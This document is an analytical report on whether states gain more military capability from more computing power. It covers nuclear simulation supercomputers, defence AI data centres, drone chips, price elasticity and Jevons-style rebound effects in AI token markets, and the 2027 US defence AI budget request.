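# Does More Computing Power Keep Paying Off for States? Military and Dual-Use Returns to Compute

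## Compute, what states use it for, and what "returns" means

Compute is computing power treated as a resource that a state can buy, own, rent or run short of, like fuel or steel. Armed forces have wanted it since the 1940s, when the first electronic computers were used to help break enemy ciphers and calculate artillery tables. Today they use it to simulate nuclear weapons, analyse intelligence and planning material with artificial intelligence (AI) models, and guide drones. The price of compute keeps falling, and defence ministries keep buying more. Does cheaper compute lead them to use more of it and spend more on it? Does each additional unit still add worthwhile military capability?

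### How to count it

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part. A machine's speed is the number of FLOPs it performs each second. An exaflop is a quintillion (10^18) per second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, tops the November 2026 ranking of the world's supercomputers at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

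That figure depends heavily on the test. The ranking uses a dense set of equations that suits modern chips very well. On a second test, which resembles the irregular, memory-intensive work of many physical simulations, LineShine reached 22 petaflops, one per cent of its speed on the first. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) shows a similar gap for the American machine El Capitan, which reached 1,809 petaflops on the first test and 17.4 on the second. A claim that a state has doubled its compute therefore means little unless the reader knows the task.

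AI compute is usually counted in accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. The common unit is the H100, a data-centre accelerator from the American firm Nvidia. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI put the world's cumulative AI capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that this stock tripled in 2025 and that five American cloud companies owned 71% of it at the end of that year, leaving 29% for everyone else, including defence ministries. Most AI compute is thus in civilian hands, and much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same chips can serve civilian and military ends.

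An AI model uses compute at two stages: training, which builds the model, and inference, which happens each time the model runs. Providers meter inference by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI and national power, likens training to designing and prototyping a new aircraft. Inference would then be like flying it, which uses fuel on every flight. Each kind of compute can partly substitute for the other, since a model that spends longer on each problem can match one that had more training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) therefore proposes estimating capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. Counting only training compute would miss part of what a state can do with a model.

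### Three forms of military compute

The oldest of the three is the supercomputer for simulation. The United States stopped underground nuclear explosive tests in 1992 and three years later began a programme to maintain confidence in its ageing warheads without such tests. The programme's newest large machine is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. It ran at 1.742 exaflops at its launch, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*. LLNL's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) gives three reasons for wanting this much computing power: better physics and algorithms, finer detail in three dimensions, and larger ensembles, which are batches of runs of the same problem with slightly different inputs that show how far to trust the answer. Some defence users need far less. Since 2022, the French atomic energy commission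 (CEA) has run a classified computing centre for its defence partners at about 2 petaflops, roughly a thousandth of El Capitan's speed.

Data centres for AI are newer. The US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, wants to replace scattered clusters of accelerators with secure, government-owned centres under a plan called the AI Arsenal. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) puts the multi-year request at $46.0 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives a figure of $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027.

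States can rent computing power instead of owning it. The leading AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, and the American plan also includes commercial capacity for surges. The need for secrecy pushes armed forces towards owning their machines. Bertrand Rondepierre, head of France's defence AI agency, told the French Ministry of the Armed Forces in an interview that the agency works daily with highly sensitive data and had no powerful machine cleared to process it. The ministry has since bought one, Asgard, which now trains models on classified data, according to its *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026).

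States also use small chips inside weapons and sensors. A speaker at *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained that a drone maker can add AI by attaching a module that sometimes consists of just a camera and a chip. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that they fit these cheap processors. Autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and cut the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules, so these figures deserve some caution.

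Russia has similarly relied on other countries' products. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-relevant components from Russian unmanned systems. More than half came from firms headquartered in the United States, and most were ordinary commercial electronics. Russian developers also adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Western and Chinese firms, so they benefit from training compute that somebody else paid for.

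A drone module has a minute fraction of El Capitan's compute, so the quantity of compute is a poor guide to military value across the three forms. The jump in hit rates came from going from no onboard navigation to some, so it does not show that more compute in the drone would help further. A buyer deciding on the next purchase has to work out separately what a chip ten times as fast would add.

### Demand and returns

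Economists use the price elasticity of demand to measure how much more compute a state buys when the price drops. It is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's total use of coal, and people now ask whether more efficient computing will raise the total use of compute.

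Returns are what extra compute achieves, and the marginal return is the extra result from one more unit of compute. The table uses invented numbers to show how scores on a useful test change under different patterns of returns, each over the same four tenfold increases in compute.

| Units of compute | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Logarithmic returns | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
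| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 316 | 40 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Under constant returns, every unit of compute adds as much as the last. Under diminishing returns, each further unit still adds something, but less than the one before; the column here follows the square root of compute. Logarithmic returns are a severe case of diminishing returns, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same fixed amount. The first ten-point gain in the logarithmic column takes 9 extra units and the fourth takes 9,000, so the marginal return has fallen a thousandfold. Past the point of saturation, more compute adds almost nothing. The last two columns both end at 50, but a buyer facing saturation could have reached 49 with 100 units, using 99% less compute.

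With logarithmic returns, a buyer facing a fixed price for compute must spend ten times as much for each additional ten points. If the price falls tenfold every few years, however, a constant budget is enough to gain another ten points each time.

The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose a ministry values every point on the test equally and buys compute until the last unit is worth just what it costs. If the price falls to a tenth, the ministry in the square-root column will buy a hundred times as much compute and spend ten times as much money, even though its last unit achieves only a tenth of what the last unit did before. In the logarithmic column, it will buy ten times as much compute and spend the same amount as before. Rising purchases therefore don't prove that returns are strong. It would also be a mistake to infer weak returns from low purchases, because a ministry may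 buy little for lack of electricity or cleared staff while each further unit would still achieve a great deal.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) make a serious case for buying huge amounts of compute even if little of it produces anything useful. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, was written at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. They consider problems where a solution is hard to find but easy to check, such as a new method for breaking codes. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year for about a million dollars. They estimate that an AI system could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, a machine's attempt is worth making even if it is only about a millionth as likely to succeed as the human team's.

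If each independent attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten attempts, 10% with a hundred, 63% with a thousand and nearly 100% with ten thousand. Returns on this one problem are therefore nearly constant at first, then shrink to almost nothing. Independence is the weak assumption, because many copies of one model may keep repeating the same bad idea. The gains would then flatten earlier, perhaps well short of success. Generous and colleagues expect AI systems to explore more varied ideas than small human teams do, but concede that no theory predicts what a hundred thousand such systems would find.

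### From the price of a chip to the response of a rival

Five steps lead from cheaper compute to a change in the balance between states. The price falls, armed forces buy more compute, and their simulations and models become more capable. That capability changes some military result, such as targets hit, networks defended or warheads certified. Rivals then respond by copying the advance, countering it or buying more compute themselves.

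The losses at each step from compute to military results multiply. If capability rises half as fast as compute in percentage terms, and military results rise half as fast as capability, a 40% increase in compute improves military results by about 10%, before any rival reacts.

A gain can also vanish between one link and the next. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, and they treat weather as representative of the complex physics behind modern weapons. Yet the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Engineers who get simulation results faster still have to wait for construction. At the last link, the opponent can undo a gain by adapting. CSIS found that Ukrainian target-recognition models need constant retraining on fresh battlefield data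 because Russian forces keep changing how they hide.

The shipyard and the battlefield data are complements to compute, meaning that compute needs them and cannot easily replace them. The Department of War book lists data, models and talent alongside computing power as the foundations of military AI. It also includes a $52.9 billion request for critical munitions, which are needed to strike the targets that computers help identify faster. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above one, plentiful compute can make up for a shortage of another input, but when it is below one, the scarcer input limits output and extra compute adds little. The codebreaking argument from Los Alamos assumes that machines can largely replace mathematicians, whereas processors are not a substitute for artillery shells. Much of the disagreement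 about military returns to compute is over which of these cases is typical.

A defence ministry deciding whether to spend its next billion on accelerators or munitions needs to compare their marginal returns. Marginal returns also matter for export controls. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, class integrated circuits among the goods that make a state vulnerable because supply is concentrated and substitutes are few, but withholding them hurts a rival only as much as the rival would have gained from using them. Current American rules cover large accelerators but not small hardware that runs AI models locally, as Shilov (2026) notes in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile*, which reports a Ukrainian claim about one such chip. If small chips bring the best military returns, the controls target the wrong hardware. If rivals' purchases merely cancel each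 other out, both sides would be better off buying less, provided each could trust the other to do the same.

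## What happens to demand when computing gets cheaper

In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons expected better steam engines to increase Britain's coal use, though many people at the time hoped they would make the country's coal last longer. An engine that burns less coal for the same work makes that work cheaper, so mills and mines do more of it, and firms that could not afford steam before start to use it. If the extra work burns more coal than the better engines save on existing work, total coal use rises. His best-known example was Scottish ironmaking, where the coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, while the industry's total coal use rose tenfold.

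Those figures imply that iron output grew at least thirtyfold. Efficiency cannot have been the only reason, since Britain was building its railways in the same years and would have wanted more iron even at the old price. Almost all the evidence on computing has the same weakness. Prices fall while the technology improves and new customers arrive, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth in demand came from lower prices.

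### Efficiency, price and spending

Suppose buyers' price elasticity of demand for a computing task, such as running a simulation or summarising a document, is e. If the price of a task falls by a factor of g, they buy g^e times as many.

When better software makes a task cheaper, each task needs only 1/g of the compute it needed before. Buyers want g^e times as many tasks, so total compute use changes by a factor of g^e × 1/g, which is g^(e−1). Spending changes by the same factor, because the price of an hour on a chip stays the same.

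Tasks also get cheaper when hardware does. If chips cost 1/g of what they did and the software stays the same, buyers again want g^e times as many tasks. Each task takes as much compute as before, so compute use also changes by a factor of g^e. Spending is compute use times the new price, so it changes by a factor of g^(e−1).

The table works this out for a tenfold improvement. Each figure is a multiple of the starting level.

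| Elasticity | Compute use after a tenfold efficiency gain | Compute use after a tenfold fall in hardware prices | Spending in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 3.2 |

Cheaper hardware raises compute use whenever the price elasticity of demand is above zero. At an elasticity of 0.5, a buyer facing a ninefold price drop uses three times as much compute and spends a third as much on it. An efficiency gain, which reduces the compute needed for each task, raises total compute use only when the elasticity is above one, the case Jevons had in mind.

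Economists express this as a rebound, the share of the expected saving that extra use offsets. A tenfold efficiency gain would save 90% of the compute if nobody changed their behaviour. At an elasticity of 0.5, the actual saving is 68%, so the rebound is about 24%. The rebound is 100% at an elasticity of one and 340% at 1.5.

The elasticity depends on the returns a buyer gets from compute. The imaginary ministry in the previous section had an elasticity of exactly one when returns were logarithmic and two when they followed the square root of compute. A buyer close to saturation would have an elasticity near zero, because more compute would bring it little benefit.

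Writers on AI talk past each other about the Jevons paradox because some use it to mean that people use more computing as it gets cheaper, and others to mean that they spend more on it in total. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action", meaning that spending had gone up. Phillips (2026) wrote in November, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that Jevons was "spot on" because people were using more tokens as tokens got cheaper, but added that spending had slowed sharply. The economists Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) use both meanings in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Their introduction describes the paradox as lower prices raising the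 quantity demanded, but their formal model requires total spending to rise.

If any increase in quantity counts as a Jevons effect, almost everything shows one, because people nearly always buy more of something when its price drops. Counting tokens also measures the work the engine does rather than the coal it burns, which in this analogy is compute. If better software cuts both the price of a token and the compute it requires to a tenth, and buyers use five times as many tokens, they spend half as much and use half as much compute.

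### How fast the price is falling

The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, according to a 2025 essay from Epoch AI. That is an average fall of about 1.6-fold a year.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. They compared the cheapest ways to reach a given score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

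The rate varies widely. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles. They also fall fastest when a score is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early price drop comes from shrinking profit margins, and the compute behind each answer has fallen by less than the price.

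Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark level falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year, probably because the price per token reflects less of the improvement in the models. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for some of the fall. Another reader pointed out that finished work also needs retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. This second point matters a good deal to a defence ministry because it cannot skip the approval.

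Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for about a sixth of the decline on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 1.5-fold of the 13-fold annual drop. The remaining factor of about 8.5 comes from models that need less compute per answer and from thinner margins. If all of the 8.5 is efficiency, the two formulas combine, and compute use changes each year by a factor of 1.5^e × 8.5^(e−1), where e is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, compute use would fall by more than half every year. At 1, it would grow by 50% on a flat budget, and at 1.5 it would grow more than fivefold. Compute use would hold steady at an elasticity of about 0.83, and spending would hold steady at 1. In the narrow range between those values, buyers would use more compute each year and spend less on it.

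All of this assumes that buyers can get as many chips as they want at the going price, which they could not in 2026. Phillips reports that rental prices for graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI accelerators, rose over the year while token prices fell sharply. When chips are scarce, extra demand pushes up their price and adds less to the quantity in use. A state that rents accelerators to run its own models may then pay more per hour, even as a civilian firm that buys finished answers pays far less for each one.

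### Computers since 1959

The longest record of how buyers respond to falling prices comes from ordinary computers. According to Epoch AI's essay, spending on computing was a negligible share of US output in 1959 and had grown to about 1% by 2000, after four decades of steep price falls. That share then fell, and spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% of output when the essay appeared.

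Epoch AI interprets this as a fall in the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else, from above one to below one. Because computing is such a small part of the economy, this elasticity nearly equals the price elasticity of demand. Epoch AI attributes the change to saturation. Each new product, such as the smartphone, brings a surge of spending, but a second phone is of little use because a person can use only one at a time.

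The drop in computing's share of spending after 2000 was mild, given how far prices fell. If computing would have kept its 1% share at constant prices, and hardware prices kept falling at between half of Nordhaus's pace and the full pace, a decline to 0.6% over 25 years implies an elasticity of roughly 0.91 to 0.96. People still bought thousands of times more computing, even as its share of their spending shrank.

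AI could follow the same course. Epoch AI argues that once nearly everyone has a good model for routine tasks, a method that halves the compute needed would mostly halve the compute used. But it expects AI spending to keep rising, for two reasons. Better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding, since the same compute yields a stronger model. They also make AI services cheaper relative to human labour, so firms that can replace workers with AI will shift their spending towards it. Workers' pay equals about 60% of US output. If AI could do all of that work, spending on compute might rise a hundredfold.

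The hundredfold rise depends on machines that can replace workers across the whole economy, which do not yet exist. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest public ones, on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, though the models are improving quickly, so this result is a poor guide to 2030.

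The essay appeared soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable ones, and many commentators predicted that demand for chips would drop. Epoch AI answered that the compute needed for a given level of performance had already been falling about threefold a year while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. This shows that efficiency need not reduce spending, but not that it caused the increase, because investors were also pouring money into a technology that had just begun to work. Scottish coal figures cannot establish the effect of cheaper iron for much the same reason.

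Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A developer that spends at this rate is betting on future customers, so its spending is not evidence of how current customers respond when prices fall.

### What buyers of AI do when prices fall

Demirer and colleagues got their data on these customers from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection, and from company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They estimated their elasticities using only the OpenRouter data.

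Comparing prices and use across different models would be misleading, because better models cost more and also attract more users. The researchers avoided this problem by using open-source models, which any company with enough chips can host. Several providers often sell the same model at different prices, so comparing them holds the model's quality constant. The data included 32,539 daily observations of how many tokens of a given model a provider sold, along with the price, speed, delay before the first token, and length of text the model could accept.

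The elasticity was 0.55 with no allowance for differences between models. Comparing providers of the same model raised it to 1.08. The preferred version also allowed for each provider's usual popularity and for anything that affected a whole model on a given day, such as a burst of publicity. It gave an elasticity of 1.11, so a price cut of 10% went with about 11% more tokens. The standard error was 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 1.5.

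Even 1.11 would be too high for the market as a whole, because it includes customers who switch from one provider to another. In an invented example, two providers each sell 100 tokens of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and its sales rise to 111, but eight of the eleven extra tokens come from the other provider's customers. The elasticity for that provider is about 1.1. Across the market, sales have grown by three tokens in 200, or 1.5%, after a 5% fall in the average price, so the market's elasticity is only 0.3. Nobody has measured the real share of switching in the 1.11. Lisk (2026), also using OpenRouter data, found that buyers switch much more readily among open-source models, or among proprietary ones, than between the two groups. Switching between two hosts of an identical model should be easier still. Some of this switching is automatic, because OpenRouter's software picks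 the provider, partly on price, when the user does not.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely across the market in the short run. This is reasonable, but they infer it from an argument about switching rather than a direct estimate for the market. Their evidence also comes only from open-source models, while closed models handled most of the tokens in their data.

In their data, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that buyers paid per token barely moved in 2025. It stayed near $1 per million tokens for the text that users send in and between about $2 and $4 for the text that models write. Buyers were switching to better models, which the simple algebra leaves out. The model behind the median token scored 0.30 on a combined index of benchmark results in January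 2025 and 0.44 at the end of the year.

A buyer can respond to cheaper computing by getting the same work for less, getting more of it, or getting better work at the old price. In 2025 buyers shifted to better work so strongly that the average price paid did not fall, even though the same work had become cheaper. But for many jobs the extra quality was not worth the money. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while people who wanted translations used models averaging 0.32. Nine-tenths of all tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower, when the best available scored above 0.7.

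A later version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, appeared in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026. Its abstract keeps the thousandfold price fall and the variety of demand but does not mention elasticities or Azure, so the estimates of 1.08 and 1.11 are best treated as preliminary, as the working paper described them. In passages quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the article gives three causes of the price fall: models that need fewer parameters for the same performance, better hardware and serving systems, and competition. Only the first two reduce the cost of producing an answer. Competition can lower the price customers pay without changing the compute used for each answer.

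### When spending stopped keeping up

According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), the average price per paid token on the platform fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, while the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. Taken at face value, those figures imply a price elasticity of demand of about 2.2, well above the threshold of 1 beyond which lower prices raise total spending (the Jevons effect).

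These figures should not be taken at face value. Much of the growth came from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. Their share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. Agents became more capable over that period, so people would have used them more even if prices had not changed. Agents also send the same material back to the model at every step, and providers charge about an eighth as much for text they have already stored. By early November, tokens used by agents cost $0.12 per million, while those used by humans cost $0.41. Buyers also moved to cheaper open-weight models. Part of the 84% fall in price therefore comes from a change in the kinds of tokens people buy, and the price of any given kind may have fallen by less.

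The trend within the year is more informative than the total. OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The second-quarter figure probably owes more to the arrival of agents than to price. In the latest four-week comparison, the price fell by 28%, token use rose by 39% and spending stayed the same, which implies an elasticity of one.

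Other companies seem to be doing something similar. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, a firm that tracks business spending, told Phillips that the businesses using AI the most were also slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model could now do a lot of the work. This looks like the beginning of saturation for some tasks, although a few months of data during a price war are thin evidence. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also estimate that OpenRouter handles only just under 1% of all language model inference. It draws heavily on young software companies, which are very different customers from armed forces.

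### Why the long run may be different

A company can build new products, retrain staff and drop old methods if a price cut lasts five years, but not if it lasts a week. Demirer and colleagues accept that their daily data cannot capture these slower changes, and they leave open the possibility of a Jevons effect over longer periods. The journal article adds, in a passage quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, that the applications needed to turn models into usable products were still at an early stage outside a few industries. As those applications mature, the same price cut should lead to a larger increase in use.

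A small commercial experiment supports the same conclusion. In 2026, OpenRouter temporarily discounted two OpenAI models, and many of the people who tried them kept using them after the discounts ended. OpenRouter reported that average daily use was higher after the discounts than during them, though mostly because of a few very large users. Comparing each day's token use with that day's price would miss this lasting effect, or even make it look as if higher prices increased use. Because the result depends on so few customers, it shows that such an effect can happen but gives little idea of its usual size.

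Evidence from other markets gives reason for caution. According to Epoch AI's essay, most studies of modern energy use find a rebound below 100%, meaning that increased use offsets only part of the savings from efficiency and total consumption falls. More economical cars have tended to cut fuel use, because the hours in a day limit how much people drive. More efficient use of water, however, has often increased total water use, because farmers with spare land can irrigate more fields.

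AI is currently more like the farm, because there is still a lot of work that nobody has given to a machine. A long-run elasticity of about one or somewhat higher therefore seems more likely to me than the 0.3 in the invented example, but no study has measured it. This uncertainty matters more for spending on compute than for the amount in use. Hardware keeps getting cheaper over the long run, so total compute use can grow even if the elasticity is slightly below one, as happened with ordinary computers after 2000.

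Armed forces have even less in common with OpenRouter's daily customers. A software developer can switch to a cheaper provider in an afternoon, but a defense ministry has to get funding, electricity and approval for a secure building before it can use more chips. It will take years to respond to a lower price, and by then price may be only a minor reason to buy.

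## How much defence ministries spend on computing, and why

A defence ministry earns no revenue from the computing power it buys, so it cannot use profit to judge whether a purchase was worth the money. A software company can see within months whether customers will pay for the result. Politicians set the ministry's total budget after arguing about wars, taxes and rivals, with little regard for the price of chips. The US Department of Defense also struggles to account for the money afterwards. It failed its ninth audit in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), and hopes to pass in 2028.

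The total then goes into separate accounts, and officials cannot freely move money between them. El Capitan belongs to the Department of Energy, and Congress funds nuclear weapons programmes in a different bill from the rest of defence, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes. New data centres are mostly paid for with procurement money, while AI software is usually funded from the account that also covers fuel and repairs.

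Budget rules like these can produce a price elasticity on their own. Suppose a command has $10 million a year that it may spend only on renting accelerators. When the hourly price halves, it rents twice as many hours, and an economist would calculate a price elasticity of one. Another command needs a single machine for a classified network and buys one whether it costs $10 million or $5 million, so its elasticity is zero. Neither elasticity measures the benefit of an extra hour of computing.

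Secrecy further weakens the effect of chip prices on spending. DefenseScoop reported that the centres planned under the AI Arsenal must be hardened and meet the standard for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a space approved for handling classified intelligence. The costs of walls, guards, cleared staff and power supplies do not fall when accelerators get cheaper. If accelerators made up 60% of the cost of such a site, halving their price would cut the total by 30%.

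### The $46 billion request

In April 2026 the Department of War asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027. Of this, $1.1 trillion was to come from the annual spending bills and $350 billion from mandatory funding, which Congress would provide through a separate law. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46.0 billion of the mandatory funding under "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", about 3% of the total request.

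Press reports have given three different figures for the plan, and the line items at the back of the document explain why.

| Who would spend it | Type of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
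| Total | | $46.0 billion |

The first line matches the $29.5 billion that DefenseScoop reported for the AI Arsenal initiative. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* covers the second. Adding the three published figures together counts the same money twice. The department's table puts all of the $46.0 billion in fiscal 2027, so the $29.5 billion is not its first annual instalment. But MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, describes the larger sum as a multi-year effort. Presumably Congress was to grant the money at once and the department was to spend it over several years.

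The plan covers a central site for training models, regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, containerised equipment for use in the field, and some capacity that contractors would own and run. More than a quarter of the request is for operation and maintenance, costs that continue after the chips are installed.

The department's overview justifies the request by calling the current practice of buying scattered clusters of accelerators inefficient and "fiscally unsustainable". It says the request would improve federal buying power and bring a lasting strategic advantage. It does not list cheaper computing as a reason, so it gives no support to the idea that falling prices prompted the request. However, budget documents are written to persuade Congress, which makes them weak evidence of their authors' motives.

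The public documents do not disclose how many accelerators the $29.5 billion for AI infrastructure was meant to buy, or how much of it would go to construction. The same table lists 1,429 interceptor missiles for the Army at $6.1 billion, or about $4.3 million each, but its quantity column is empty for AI infrastructure, so readers cannot calculate a unit price.

### What Congress had passed by December 2026

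By 3 December, Congress had enacted none of the $46.0 billion. All of it depended on a bill passed through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, and no such bill had emerged. The House Armed Services Committee had left the $350 billion out of its defence policy bill in May, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. President Trump was still calling for the money on 12 November, according to Rainey's *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (2026). A week later, Newsroom America quoted the committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, saying that a bill of that size was "not going to happen".

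Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on 23 November that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee thought Congress had run out of time for it. Congress is unlikely to approve it later because, following the midterm elections, Democrats take over the House on 3 January and Republicans can then no longer pass a reconciliation bill on their own.

The ordinary budget was also unfinished. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that neither chamber had completed the year's twelve spending bills. A stopgap law was keeping the government open until 11 December. Such laws generally continue existing programmes at existing levels and do not fund new ones. The $4.2 billion line had received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog, and the Senate committee points out that stopgaps do not extend programmes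 funded through reconciliation. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that on 3 December the Senate majority leader was preparing a package combining another stopgap with the defence policy bill, but that the full-year defence total was still undecided.

Under the Senate's plan, the annual bills could have covered only a small part of the AI request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into annual funding. Munitions contracts, missile defence, F-35 fighters and drones appear to take about $59 billion of that, leaving at most around $10 billion for everything else, including any AI infrastructure. The bill was only a committee proposal at that stage.

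A law would not have meant immediate spending either. *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) reported that the reconciliation act of July 2025 gave the department $152.3 billion. According to the Senate committee, almost a year later the department had obligated only half of the money, meaning that it had signed contracts or otherwise committed itself to pay. The committee has an interest here, since it controls the annual bills and wants defence money to pass through them. Still, AI prices fall so fast that when a contract comes a year or more after the law, the department may be buying something very different from what its budget officers costed.

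MeriTalk reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that without the extra money the department would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast" and might turn to cheaper autonomous platforms. The department can also look for computing power outside the request. In July it was in talks with SpaceX about data-centre capacity worth billions of dollars, though Chen (2026), in *SpaceX reportedly eyes Pentagon AI infrastructure deal*, warned that the deal could fall through. Military compute may well grow in 2027 even though Congress has not funded the AI Arsenal. The size of any increase will depend on how much the department can take from its other accounts.

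### Earlier budgets and smaller purchases

Before 2026 the sums were far smaller. By its own count, the department requested $874 million for AI in fiscal 2022 and $1.8 billion in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025. The fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, a much wider category that includes the vehicles themselves. For fiscal 2027, MeriTalk reports a combined $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, which links sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Of that, $46.0 billion is for infrastructure, which leaves $12.5 billion for the rest.

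These numbers are close to worthless as a measure of spending growth, even though they rise more than thirtyfold in two years, because the label changes almost every year and Congress never provided most of the money in the last figure. None of the earlier totals separates computing power from software, staff or research, so paying engineers to clean drone footage and buying accelerators can both appear under AI.

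Congress has also put AI money into packages with other purposes. According to Cushman's *Pentagon Budget 2026*, the 2025 reconciliation act included $15 billion for bringing low-cost weapons into production, with AI as one item among several. Working out how much of that went to compute would require seeing the contracts.

Contract records are a better guide to spending than budget requests because they show what an agency signed. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* finds significant growth in federal AI contracts. An earlier Brookings study, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* by Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), shows how such data can be misread. Between August 2022 and August 2023, the potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts rose about sixteenfold, from $269 million to $4.3 billion, while the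 money it had committed rose about threefold, from $190 million to $557 million. The two differ because a contract's potential value is a ceiling that the buyer may never reach.

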